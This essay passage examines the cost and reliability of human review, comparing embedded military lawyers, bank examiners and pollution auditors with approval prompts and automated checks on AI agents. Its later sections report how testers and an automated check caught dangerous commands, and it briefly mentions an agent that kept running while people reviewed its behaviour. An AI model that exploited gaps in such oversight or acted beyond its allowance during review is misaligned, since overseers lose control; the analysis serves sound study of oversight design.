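In the earlier example, where one action in 1,000 is bad, the left side is $17.50 and false alarms cost about $2 per action. That leaves $15.50 for c and D together.

Suppose one adviser handles all the cases, which arrive at random, and each review takes five minutes on average. The adviser costs $120 an hour whether busy or idle, and each hour of waiting costs the operator $5. The total delay includes the review.

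| Share of time the adviser is busy | Adviser's cost per action (c) | Average delay | Cost of delay (D) | c + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20.00 | 10 minutes | $0.83 | $20.83 |
| 80% | $12.50 | 25 minutes | $2.08 | $14.58 |
| 95% | $10.53 | 100 minutes | $8.33 | $18.86 |

Only the middle row is below $15.50. The adviser's judgment is equally good in all three rows, so an organisation could hire an excellent adviser and still lose money by giving them too little or too much to do. An underused adviser can at least spend the spare time reading about the operator's work, which should make later reviews quicker.

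Choosing the right cases matters more than fine-tuning the workload, because every reviewed action incurs the cost of delay but review brings a benefit only when the action is bad. If software selected 2 per cent of actions for review and those included half of the bad ones, one selected action in 40 would be bad, and the left side of the test would rise from $17.50 to $437.50. Waiting overnight for a lawyer would then be worth the cost. But the other half of the bad actions would go ahead without any advice, so the arrangement depends on how well the software selects.

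D is also rarely a steady $5 an hour. A commander may want to strike a car before it enters a town 12 minutes away. An 11-minute delay does almost no harm, but after 13 minutes the commander must either give up the target or put the town's residents at risk. In the queueing example with eight lawyers, the average case takes 16 minutes from arrival to advice, so the advice would usually come too late. With ten lawyers, it takes just under 11 minutes. Troops under fire may not have even that long, and some may die while they wait.

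A military strike on a building can usually wait for legal review, because the building will still be there tomorrow. A commander may want to hit it in the first hours of a war, before the enemy can move what is inside, but that is a reason to review the strike earlier and seldom a reason to skip the review. How long an AI agent can wait also depends on the action. Delaying a refund from this afternoon until tonight will probably upset nobody, but an agent defending a network during an attack can't wait for a meeting. A sensible system would set a different time limit for each kind of action and specify in advance what happens when the limit runs out. If the action goes ahead by default, an overloaded adviser in effect approves every action they don't review in time.

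### Idle agents and extra code

Two figures from Anthropic seem to measure what D costs in practice. One is that sessions with Claude spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people. This figure comes from the study by Wilmers and colleagues, which Pistillo and colleagues quote as "around 80% idly waiting for human input". PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says the figure covers interactive sessions, which an employee runs directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes it as a share of elapsed time, but the article's standfirst gives it as 80 per cent of delays, which would be a different quantity.

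The figure describes only how the time divides up, so it doesn't show that agents would finish five times sooner if nobody kept them waiting. An agent counts as waiting for human input when it has finished its task and needs a new one, or when its user is reading the results or is away. Removing the person would end the wait, but the agent would then have no next instruction to work on.

Idle agents may not be a problem. An employee might look after five agents in rotation, spending two minutes on each, after which that agent works alone for two minutes. Each agent would be idle for eight minutes in every ten, but the employee would always be busy. Adding a sixth agent would increase each agent's idle time without losing any work. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

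Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the other figure. Auto mode replaces most of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with an automated check. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted it, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project).

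The announcement gives no study design for this comparison, and the users chose their own mode. People who already produce a lot of code have the most reason to switch, because they have the most prompts to get rid of. Suppose that heavy users submit 20 pull requests a week and light users 10, whichever mode they use. If heavy users make up 60 per cent of the auto mode group and 28 per cent of the others, the auto mode group averages 16 and the others 12.8, a gap of 25 per cent even though auto mode has no effect. The true effect is probably above zero, since interruptions take time, but the comparison doesn't show how large it is. A count of pull requests also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's work.

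Anthropic has enough users to settle the question with an experiment. It could give auto mode to a random half of those who have never chosen a setting, then compare how much working code each half produces. Even the researchers who studied Anthropic's workforce did not have randomized evidence. According to PyTorchKR, they compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found a large rise in the code the adopters added, but warned that the timing of adoption was not random.

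Even a cleaner estimate would measure what programmers gain when software answers prompts they used to answer themselves. Consulting a legal adviser is different, because the adviser would come into only a few cases and take longer over each.

Some of the gain comes from agents working while people sleep. Anthropic describes how its customer Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning. An agent that stopped for permission at 1 a.m. might wait seven hours for an answer that takes one second to give. Auto mode avoids most such stops, but it returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

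Slow human review can harm customers as well as operators. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. Manual checks had taken several days, and the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day. This compares only one lender before and after it introduced the agents, and the remaining fifth probably contains the difficult applications, where an adviser would have most to contribute. Still, waiting days for credit because of a routine check harms applicants, and the lender's accounts may not show that harm.

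### Approvals that go stale

Advice can also go out of date while an action waits. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but paying the claim based on that approval would now break the rule.

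The proposed solution separates an approval, which is a record that someone agreed, from an allowance, which is a current permission to act. The system stores each fact and rule that the approval relied on. The amount was one of those facts, so when the new estimate arrives, the system cancels the allowance and decides again, which here means holding the payment and sending the claim to a senior reviewer. A change to the customer's telephone number would not affect the allowance. If a later correction brought the amount back to $4,800, the system would still need a new decision, because the case had changed in between.

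The last check has to come immediately before the payment, and nothing new must enter the record in between. Otherwise the same gap reappears, though smaller.

The paper acknowledges that a simple check of the amount at the moment of payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The problem in its second example is harder to catch. A senior underwriter considers three ways in which a commercial property departs from the insurer's guidelines, and approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth. A check of the amount and the signature would let the policy through, because the property's value has not changed and the right person has signed. The system catches the problem because it recorded what the approval was based on, which did not include the fourth departure.

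In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It held 14 of the actions and started a remedy for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so it could not have found any of them. The replay fairly demonstrates that the mechanism works as intended, but it does not measure how often approvals become invalid at a real insurer.

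The longer an approval waits, the more likely it is to be stale. If a relevant fact changes on average once every ten hours, an approval that waits an hour will be stale about 10 per cent of the time, and one that waits a day about 91 per cent. Stale cases also go back into the queue. With eight lawyers and 1,000 targets a day, the average wait for a review was 6 minutes. If a tenth of the cases came back for a second review, the average would rise to about 24 minutes, and the longer wait would make more approvals stale.

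The paddles in Baghdad mostly avoided this problem because everyone showed green just before the commander gave the order. Israeli staff do something similar when they check that a target approved months ago is still a military objective. Both methods rely on people checking again. The insurance system reviews an approval only when something new enters its record, so it would not have helped in a case like Minab, where nobody had updated an old entry. In such cases, an approval needs an expiry date, after which someone must confirm the facts even if nothing appears to have changed.

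Rules go out of date too. In the lender's system, someone had left a superseded policy among the documents that the agents consulted, and the agents kept running checks on customers who no longer needed them. Guda and colleagues report that the lender found such problems through internal audit and by watching the system in use, rather than through deliberate attacks on it. Any scheme in which lawyers write down their judgments in advance has this weakness, including the machine-readable judgments that Blycha and colleagues propose, because the software applies old advice just as it applies new advice, instantly and without signalling any doubt.

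### When delay prevents harm

Defenders of human review can reply that waiting sometimes helps, whereas the analysis so far treats it only as harmful. An angry commander may calm down, the revised estimate may arrive, or a colleague may remember a relevant law. If so, D is negative for some actions, and a slow adviser improves those decisions even when the advice itself isn't useful.

Whether this is right depends on what happens during the wait. When an agent stops at a permission prompt, the action stays undone until someone answers. The OpenAI agent seems to have kept running while a person reviewed its behaviour, so those two and a half hours gave it more time to do harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe such periods as temporary and unintentional transfers of control to the agent. Waiting also does damage when the proposed action would end a harm already in progress, such as by closing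 a security hole that intruders are using.

Time also helps only if someone uses it to learn something. The drone operators in Kabul had hours, but they became more certain of a mistaken belief during that time.

When a pause helps, the adviser deserves only part of the credit, because a rule could impose the same pause without a lawyer, for example by holding every large payment until the next morning. A researcher could measure what the advice adds by comparing three groups of similar decisions: some made at once, some after a fixed pause, and some after an equally long wait that ends with advice. If the pause alone prevented 20 per cent of harmful acts and the wait with advice prevented 35 per cent, the advice would add 15 percentage points, which is the benefit to weigh against the adviser's salary.

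The reply is more persuasive as an argument about pace. A queue exists because someone decided how fast cases should arrive. Seven lawyers at ten minutes a case can review at most about 1,000 targets a day, and a commander could limit strikes to that number instead of treating the lawyers as the obstacle. A company could likewise run only as many agents as its advisers can follow. Slowing down would have real drawbacks, and a rival that didn't slow down would gain an advantage. But anyone whose calculation takes the fast pace for granted will nearly always conclude that the adviser is too slow.

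## How advisers come to serve the people they advise

The fourth premise in the case for embedded advisers is that they speak candidly. Capture, in which advisers come to serve the people they advise, can make this premise false even when an adviser knows the law and has plenty of time to apply it. An operator who finds legal review too slow can hire more advisers or accept a slower pace, but finding an adviser who objects less is often cheaper.

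Advice can come to suit the operator by five routes:

- Career dependence: the operator influences the adviser's pay or promotion, so an objection costs the adviser something.
- Shared identity: the adviser comes to see events as the team does and stops noticing what an outsider would object to.
- Forum shopping: the operator picks whichever adviser or legal office is most likely to agree.
- Exclusion: the operator doesn't ask.
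- A ruling from above: someone senior settles the legal question beforehand, and the adviser on the spot only applies the answer.

Career dependence and shared identity change what an adviser says. Forum shopping, excluding advisers and rulings by superiors work even if every adviser is honest, so protecting honest advisers does little to prevent them.

### Who writes the lawyer's report

A US Army lawyer who advises on combat has two bosses, a more senior lawyer and the commander whom the lawyer advises. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a 2025 law review article by Zach Cohen, then an army captain studying law, explains how they divide the lawyer's evaluation. The senior lawyer assesses performance, and the commander judges potential by ticking a box that ranks the lawyer against other officers of the same rank. Promotion boards give that box more weight than anything else in the evaluation,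 and officers who do badly on it eventually have to leave the army.

Military lawyers have their own hierarchy, and Dickinson's interviews suggested that they benefit from it. But according to Cohen, the commander controls the most important part of their evaluations.

Cohen opens with an invented scene based on his own observations and an essay by another army lawyer. A pager wakes a lawyer after three hours' sleep. The operations room is watching drone footage of a man standing near a building, and the commander asks, "Can I kill him?" The lawyer thinks the man is too close to the building. More than a hundred people have a stake in this strike after four months of work, and they are all watching the lawyer. With some creativity, the lawyer could justify a yes. The others would then accept the lawyer as one of the team, and the commander would remember that answer when writing the lawyer's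 evaluation.

The scene combines career dependence with shared identity. If someone else wrote the evaluation, the hundred people would still be staring.

Cohen's article is good evidence that lawyers have an incentive to agree with their commanders. It relies on army regulations, essays by officers and an email from a retired major, so it can't show how often the incentive changes the advice. Some commanders have reason to reward candour, since they answer for an unlawful strike themselves. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, quotes General Phil Breedlove, a former NATO commander who made building a trusting relationship with his lawyer one of his first tasks in each new command. A commander like that might give a lower rating to a lawyer who agreed with everything.

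The army could measure the effect of career dependence by no longer having commanders evaluate the lawyers in a random half of its units, then giving the lawyers in both halves the same written cases. If the lawyers whose commanders still evaluated them approved more of the doubtful strikes, career dependence would be the likely reason. Written cases would not reproduce the pressure of being in the room, so the test would isolate the career effect but provide little evidence about shared identity.

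### Finding a way to yes

Cohen quotes the complaint that commanders demand their lawyers "find a way to say 'yes.'" The complaint may describe capture, but good lawyers also look for ways to say yes.

In 2017, reporters asked General John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, what he would do if the president ordered an illegal strike. As Just Security's *Can We Do This?* recounts, Hyten said he would tell the president it was illegal, the president would ask "What would be legal?", and the staff would come up with other options. An adviser who responds this way rejects the plan but still helps the operator pursue the goal.

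The lawyer in Cohen's scene could do the same by suggesting that the commander wait until the man walks away from the building, which would change the plan but not the lawyer's reading of the law. If the lawyer instead accepted a distance that is almost enough because the commander insists the missile is accurate, the reading of the law would change instead of the plan, which is a warning sign of capture.

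It is only a warning sign, because the first reading may have been wrong. After Vietnam, military lawyers spent years explaining to commanders that actions the commanders had ruled out were lawful. The missile's accuracy also matters legally, so if a weapons specialist confirms what the commander says, the adviser may be right to say yes.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the lawyer would read the law the same way if nobody wanted the strike. An organisation can approximate this test by having the lawyer write down their reasons, then giving the file to an outside lawyer without revealing what the commander wanted. Another check is to imagine an enemy's lawyer using the same argument to justify a strike on Americans. A lawyer who would reject the argument in that case shouldn't rely on it to justify their own side's strike.

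A lawyer's approval rate is weak evidence of whether they have been captured. A lawyer who approves 98 per cent of strikes might be captured, or might work with careful staff who drop bad plans before presenting them.

American officials have also disagreed about how close to the legal limit an operator should go. In 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, told his department to "play the ethical midfield". Michael Hayden, who led both the CIA and the National Security Agency, preferred to play so near the line that he got chalk dust on his cleats. Hayden's approach is lawful if the limit is clear. But if a lawyer's honest estimate of the limit is as likely to be too generous as too strict, an operator who always goes right up to it will break the law about half the time. The lawyer can reduce this risk by also telling the operator how uncertain the estimate is.

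### Shopping for an answer

If each lawyer has a 70 per cent chance of objecting to an unlawful plan, an operator who asks one lawyer has a 30 per cent chance of getting approval. If the operator can ask up to three lawyers, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 66 per cent. That chance is 88 per cent on a question that divides lawyers evenly, such as whether the expected deaths from a strike are excessive. Real lawyers have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes, so asking additional lawyers helps the operator less than these figures suggest, but an operator who knows which lawyer is most accommodating needs to ask only that one.

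Asking for a second opinion can also be a sensible way to correct a bad first one. It becomes forum shopping when the operator hides the first opinion or stops asking as soon as someone agrees. A log of every request that the second lawyer can read would make forum shopping harder.

The debate over interrogation after the September 2001 attacks involved both forum shopping and a ruling from above. The Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, concluded that the Geneva Conventions did not cover al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners. Government lawyers then used this conclusion to justify treatment that Cohen and West both call torture. Several of the armed services' top lawyers candidly warned against it, including an Air Force deputy who wrote a series of forceful memos in 2003, but officials who wanted a different answer already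 had one from other government lawyers.

The military lawyers' rank also made it easy to exclude them. The top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force were two-star officers at the time. An official quoted by West said that two-star officers sit "against the wall" at high-level meetings and can't attend some at all. Congress raised the posts to three stars in 2008 to give the lawyers more influence. It dropped the requirement in a 2017 law, but the posts stayed at three stars until 2025.

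A ruling from above can have a legitimate purpose. If each commander relied only on the nearest lawyer, the same strike might be judged lawful in one unit and unlawful in the next, and commanders would have a reason to look for lenient lawyers. A single authoritative office prevents this. But anyone who wants to change the advice given to thousands of people then has to influence only that office.

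### The dismissals of 2025

US law forbids anyone in the Defense Department, military or civilian, from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers and the judge advocates under them. It does much less to protect these lawyers' jobs.

In early 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* also counts the Navy's top lawyer among those dismissed, but according to West, that officer retired early and an acting successor filled the post. Hegseth said the dismissed lawyers had been "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

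This complaint would be reasonable if the lawyers had repeatedly blocked lawful orders, because an elected government is entitled to replace an adviser who keeps raising false alarms. To judge whether they did, one would need to know which orders they blocked and whether those orders were lawful.

The dismissals could affect far more people than the officers who lost their jobs. The armed forces have about 5,000 lawyers on active duty, and each now knows that a reputation as a roadblock can end a career. Some may have withheld objections as a result, but withheld objections leave no record, so the size of this effect is unknown.

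Congress responded by requiring the secretary to notify it when a service's top lawyer is removed, and to give a reason, no later than five days after the removal takes effect. The rule makes a dismissal more embarrassing but does not prevent it. By contrast, European rules forbid an organisation to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job.

### The reorganisation of 2026

On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless" review of the military's legal offices. According to Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs*, he argued that the offices had become bloated, duplicated each other's work, and kept judge advocates busy with civilian matters when commanders in the field needed them, "where seconds and minutes count". Huntley also wanted lawyers on the operations floor, so this last part of Hegseth's case is consistent with the argument for embedding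 them.

A Pentagon legal insider told Defense One that the review was probably a way to reduce accountability by shifting decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. The administration had also approved sending more than 600 judge advocates, about 12 per cent of the active-duty total, to work as temporary immigration judges, which would leave fewer to give commanders timely advice. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, asked why Hegseth kept making such assignments if he was so concerned about judge advocates doing their jobs.

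The text of the order is milder than Hegseth's language or the critics' fears suggest. *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, requires every recommendation to preserve the independence of the services' top military lawyers. The recommended division of work gives the general counsels subjects such as contracts, patents and real estate, and leaves the law of armed conflict to the uniformed lawyers. The order also lets their leaders be considered for three-star rank again.

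One provision might even reduce lawyers' career dependence on commanders. The order requires the chain of people who evaluate a lawyer to reflect that the senior lawyers, military or civilian, control "all aspects of the execution of their legal functions". If the services apply this by ending commanders' evaluations of their lawyers, which the order doesn't explicitly require, they will have adopted Cohen's main proposal. But lawyers would then depend on the secretary of defence instead of their commanders, and they may not be much safer, because the senior lawyers evaluating them can lose their own jobs for being roadblocks.

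In May, Hegseth set up a permanent panel, convened by the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, to review the whole military legal system. He wrote in a memo that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the department's lawyers, and that it should support advice that upholds the law while allowing "maximum mission effectiveness". Lepper told Defense One that Hegseth had gutted a congressionally created panel the year before and was now replacing it with one of his own.

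A permanent panel could identify lawyers who are slow or wrong, but it could also single out those who object too often. If it measures how quickly lawyers answer and how satisfied commanders are, it will favour lawyers who agree with commanders, even if its members don't intend to. It would be fairer if it also asked outside lawyers to examine a sample of the advice.

Neither side has published figures on how long commanders wait for advice or how much work the offices duplicate. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, agrees with Hegseth that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hopes the department will keep the same number of judge advocates and place them closer to commanders.

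Other departures are harder to interpret. In July 2026, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced he would retire nearly a year early. He told ProPublica's Raquel Rutledge that he had spent two years living apart from his wife and wanted to put his family first. The early departures of several other senior officers in the preceding months aren't a good reason to disbelieve him.

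### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats it suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The campaign had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups suing to obtain the government's legal reasoning. The administration says it is fighting terrorist organisations, but many outside lawyers say the strikes are unlawful killings.

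The evidence about the legal advice varies in quality. The best is the judge's ruling in that lawsuit, *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), which sets out the sequence of orders. NBC reported what a senior military lawyer advised, and The Independent and Common Dreams relay NBC's report. Turse investigated the second strike on the first boat.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The president authorises force against criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations | Court opinion |
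| 5 August | Hegseth orders strikes on suspected drug boats | Court opinion |
| August | The senior lawyer at Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean, raises legal concerns, and officials above him disregard them | NBC's sources |
| 2 September | The first boat strike takes place | Court opinion |
| 2 September | Admiral Frank Bradley asks his lawyer about a second strike, which kills the survivors | His command confirms that he sought advice |
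| 2 September | The lawyer says that a second strike would be lawful | An unnamed lawmaker's account of what Bradley said |
| 5 September | The Office of Legal Counsel issues its memo on the strikes | Court opinion |

If NBC's report is right, the lawyer at Southern Command advised candidly but did not change the decision, so the fourth premise held and the fifth failed. The Independent notes that senior officials may overrule such a lawyer, so disregarding the advice was not necessarily improper in itself. Former government lawyers writing in Just Security describe a historic collapse in both the independence of the Pentagon's lawyers and officials' deference to them.

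The memo came three days after the first strike of 2 September. The Justice Department's lawyers may have given their conclusions earlier, orally or in a draft, so the strike did not necessarily go ahead without legal advice. But for anyone still working on the opinion after the strike, a negative conclusion would have meant telling the president that his forces had just killed people unlawfully. That gave them an unusually strong reason to conclude that the strike was lawful.

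Everyone lower in the chain of command then treated the memo as settling the question. According to the ACLU, the judge found in his ruling of 30 September 2026 that the Defense Department had treated it as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes. Yet the government says it has not meaningfully circulated the memo beyond the president's inner circle. The judge observed that a commander could follow the memo's guidance without seeing it if someone had passed on its conclusions, ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports.

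A lawyer who knows only the conclusions is poorly prepared when something unexpected happens. Suppose headquarters has told the lawyer that strikes on suspected drug boats are lawful. The first missile wrecks a boat, and two men climb onto the hull. The lawyer needs to know whether the reasoning behind that conclusion covers the two men, but may never have read the document that contains it.

This was more or less the situation on 2 September. According to Turse, about 45 minutes passed between the first and second strikes, so there was time to ask for advice and think about it. The Pentagon's manual calls it "dishonorable and inhumane" to attack people whom shipwreck has left helpless. People who saw the video said the men waved. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said the admiral did not regard this as a surrender.

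The command has confirmed that Bradley asked his lawyer for advice but won't say what the advice was. According to the lawmaker, Bradley said that the lawyer thought a second strike was lawful and that no one in the room objected. If so, the lawyer may have reached that view independently, yielded to pressure, or felt bound by what senior officials had already decided. Each would be a different kind of failure, or no failure if the advice was correct, and an outsider can't tell which it was.

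One person quoted by Fox News defended the operation by saying that hundreds of people, including dozens of lawyers, had watched it. This shows only that lawyers were present. With so many there, each lawyer could easily have assumed that someone more senior would speak up if anything was wrong.

Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, retired in late 2025 with two years left in his term. Just Security relays one report that he left because his objections to the strikes had gone unheeded, and another that the chairman's legal counsel had advised commanders to ask to retire if they judged an order unlawful. Retiring lets an officer avoid taking part without openly defying the order. But each time an officer with doubts leaves, those who remain are on average less likely to object to the next order.

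### Examiners who work inside banks

Government examiners have long worked full time in the offices of the largest American banks. They have more independence than military lawyers because a public agency employs them and gives them legal powers over the bank. If they still become too sympathetic to the bank, career dependence on the organization they oversee can't be the whole explanation.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were reluctant to disagree with their superiors. Three years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a criticism of the bank's policy on conflicts of interest.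 The New York Fed denied dismissing her over that criticism, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

Beim relied mainly on interviews, and Segarra's is a single disputed case. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, provides better evidence, though the examiners it covers mostly visited banks rather than being stationed in them. Many smaller American banks have both a state and a federal regulator, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. A bank can't choose which one comes next, so it can't distort the comparison by picking the more lenient one. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did.

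The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained the gap better. A bad rating may make it harder for nearby businesses to borrow. Wanting to prevent that is a decent motive for going easy on a bank, and changing the examiner's salary would not remove it.

Embedding therefore makes an adviser better informed but less free to object. A lawyer who works beside the team learns why the commander wants a target and hears about problems early, because people trust the lawyer enough to mention them. But the lawyer also needs the team's goodwill, likes many of its members and wants them to succeed. An adviser at a distant headquarters is freer to object but often lacks the information to know when to do so. Cohen writes that a commander may see it as disloyal when a lawyer asks legal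 superiors for help. A lawyer who tries to restore some distance can thus lose the commander's trust.

### Ethics staff in technology companies

Ethics specialists in technology companies usually have less protection than bank examiners or military lawyers. The company employs them, decides what they work on and can close their team.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on conduct and security. In 2023, during a large round of layoffs, Microsoft closed an ethics team that had worked with its product designers but kept a central office that sets policy on responsible AI.

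Each company offered another explanation, so none of these events proves that a company removed someone for giving unwelcome advice. But ethicists elsewhere could see that the work carried risks without knowing who was right. After its decision, Microsoft still had the people who wrote the rules, but it had lost some of its nearest equivalent to embedded advisers, the people who sat with the designers.

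Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, mostly in technology companies, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers often had to persuade product teams one by one, and the teams cared most about launching on time. Ethical benefits were hard to express in the numbers companies use to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethicists relied on. Since product teams could usually decline their help, being excluded seems to have been at least as common a problem for the ethicists as being pressured to agree.

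The interviews suggest that an adviser who has to win each invitation will spend a lot of time being agreeable. They don't show what the products would have been like without the ethicists.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep reviewers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private firm each year to audit their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, which created career dependence and allowed forum shopping. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

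Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013. They randomly divided a large group of factories in two. One half kept the usual arrangement. In the other half:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
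- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The researchers also had independent teams measure emissions at factories in both halves to check the audit reports. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, while the true readings were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories in that half also reduced their pollution.

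Because factories were assigned to the new system at random, it is very unlikely that they were already cleaner or had more honest managers. The experiment therefore shows, as the military evidence can't, that changing who selects and pays a reviewer, and checking the reviewer's work, can change both the reports and the behaviour of the people under review.

But the researchers changed several things at once, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the central fund. A simple calculation shows why the changes may work better together. Suppose a false report earns an auditor $1,000 in future business, and getting caught costs $10,000. Lying is profitable unless re-checks catch more than one false report in ten. If a central fund pays the auditor and the next assignment is random, a false report no longer earns the extra $1,000, so even rare re-checks give the auditor a reason to tell the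 truth.

An embedded legal adviser differs from these auditors in two ways. First, a technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a definite answer, while lawyers often disagree about whether a strike would be proportionate. Re-checks would work better on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the lawyer asked for the date of the newest photograph. Second, the factories knew that the regulator could punish them for a bad report. An adviser without a veto has no comparable power, so more honest advice might have less effect than more honest audits.

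The experiment is strong evidence about career dependence and forum shopping, but it provides little evidence about shared identity because the auditors didn't work inside the factories every day.

### Separate bosses, rotation and protected dissent

Cohen recommends that only senior lawyers evaluate the lawyers who advise on combat. He acknowledges that his recommendation assumes combat advisers would give better advice if their commanders had no control over their careers. The Gujarat result makes this assumption more plausible.

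There are precedents for making advisers more independent, but none amounts to a test. The army has set up independent prosecutors for sexual assault and other serious crimes, whose decisions bind commanders, but Cohen thinks it is too early to judge them. About half of corporate compliance officers report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. Israel's military lawyers answer only to other lawyers, though commanders may be less open with an adviser from outside the unit. A compromise would let the commander comment on whether a lawyer was prompt and well informed, but have senior lawyers rank the lawyer.

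Rotation is meant to keep advisers from coming to identify with the people they advise. The bank study supports alternating between two agencies, which is different from rotating individuals within one, because a new examiner from the same agency may bring the same habits. Rotation also loses the familiarity that lets an embedded adviser work quickly. An organisation with two advisers on a team could replace one at a time, so that the team always has one who knows the work and one who hasn't yet got used to it.

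Many laws and policies protect dissent, but the evidence that these protections change what people say is weak. American military lawyers had a legal guarantee of independence throughout 2025. In the Ghent hospital trial, even an anonymous alert brought in far too few reports, partly because the staff's attention faded, which protection against retaliation would not fix. Asking every adviser for a written view before the discussion starts might work better, because objecting would then take no special courage.

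Written views would also leave a record, which helps against exclusion and forum shopping. The European regulators recommend that an organisation write down its reasons for rejecting a data protection officer's advice, which has the same benefit. For a few serious acts, a rule can require consultation in advance, as the hospital in Kaohsiung does before staff withdraw life support. The operator may still avoid the rule by describing the act as something else.

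None of these measures does much about a ruling from above, because a lawyer with a secure job, a central salary and a written record of dissent may still have to apply a senior office's answer. The usual remedy is to let outsiders read the reasoning and challenge it in court, in a legislature or in the press. Some members of Congress have read the boat-strike memo and criticised it. In September 2026 the judge in the lawsuit rejected several of the government's grounds for keeping the memo secret, but he left open whether the public may read it and ordered the government to show who else has seen it. On 27 October, almost fourteen months after the first strike, he refused the government's request to withdraw that order.

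## What people and automated checks catch when AI agents act

An adviser who is free to object still has to notice that something is wrong. The third premise in the case for embedded advisers is that they learn enough, in time, to do so. A permission prompt seems to guarantee both, because it shows the exact command the agent is about to run and pauses the agent for as long as the person answering needs to decide.

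### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested how well people use that opportunity and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands.

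The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6 per cent), and the check blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports the number of sessions in which only one of the two caught the command, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
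| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers therefore caught six of the 116 commands the check missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had spotted these as often as the rest, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people too. The announcement doesn't give the number of different commands used in the study. If there were only a few, a single command that the check usually misses could explain most of its errors.

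Escalation could also undo much of the check's advantage. If testers had made the final decision on every command the check blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, 800 of the 937 would have gone ahead. People would probably look harder at a command that software had just marked as dangerous, particularly if such warnings were rare, but the study didn't measure how much harder.

Testers also did worse as the sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is fatigue, but part of the drop could come from a change in which testers were being counted, since those who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts than those who stop to read. A study could separate the two effects by placing the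 dangerous command at a random point and counting the testers who never reached it.

### How much the study says about advisers

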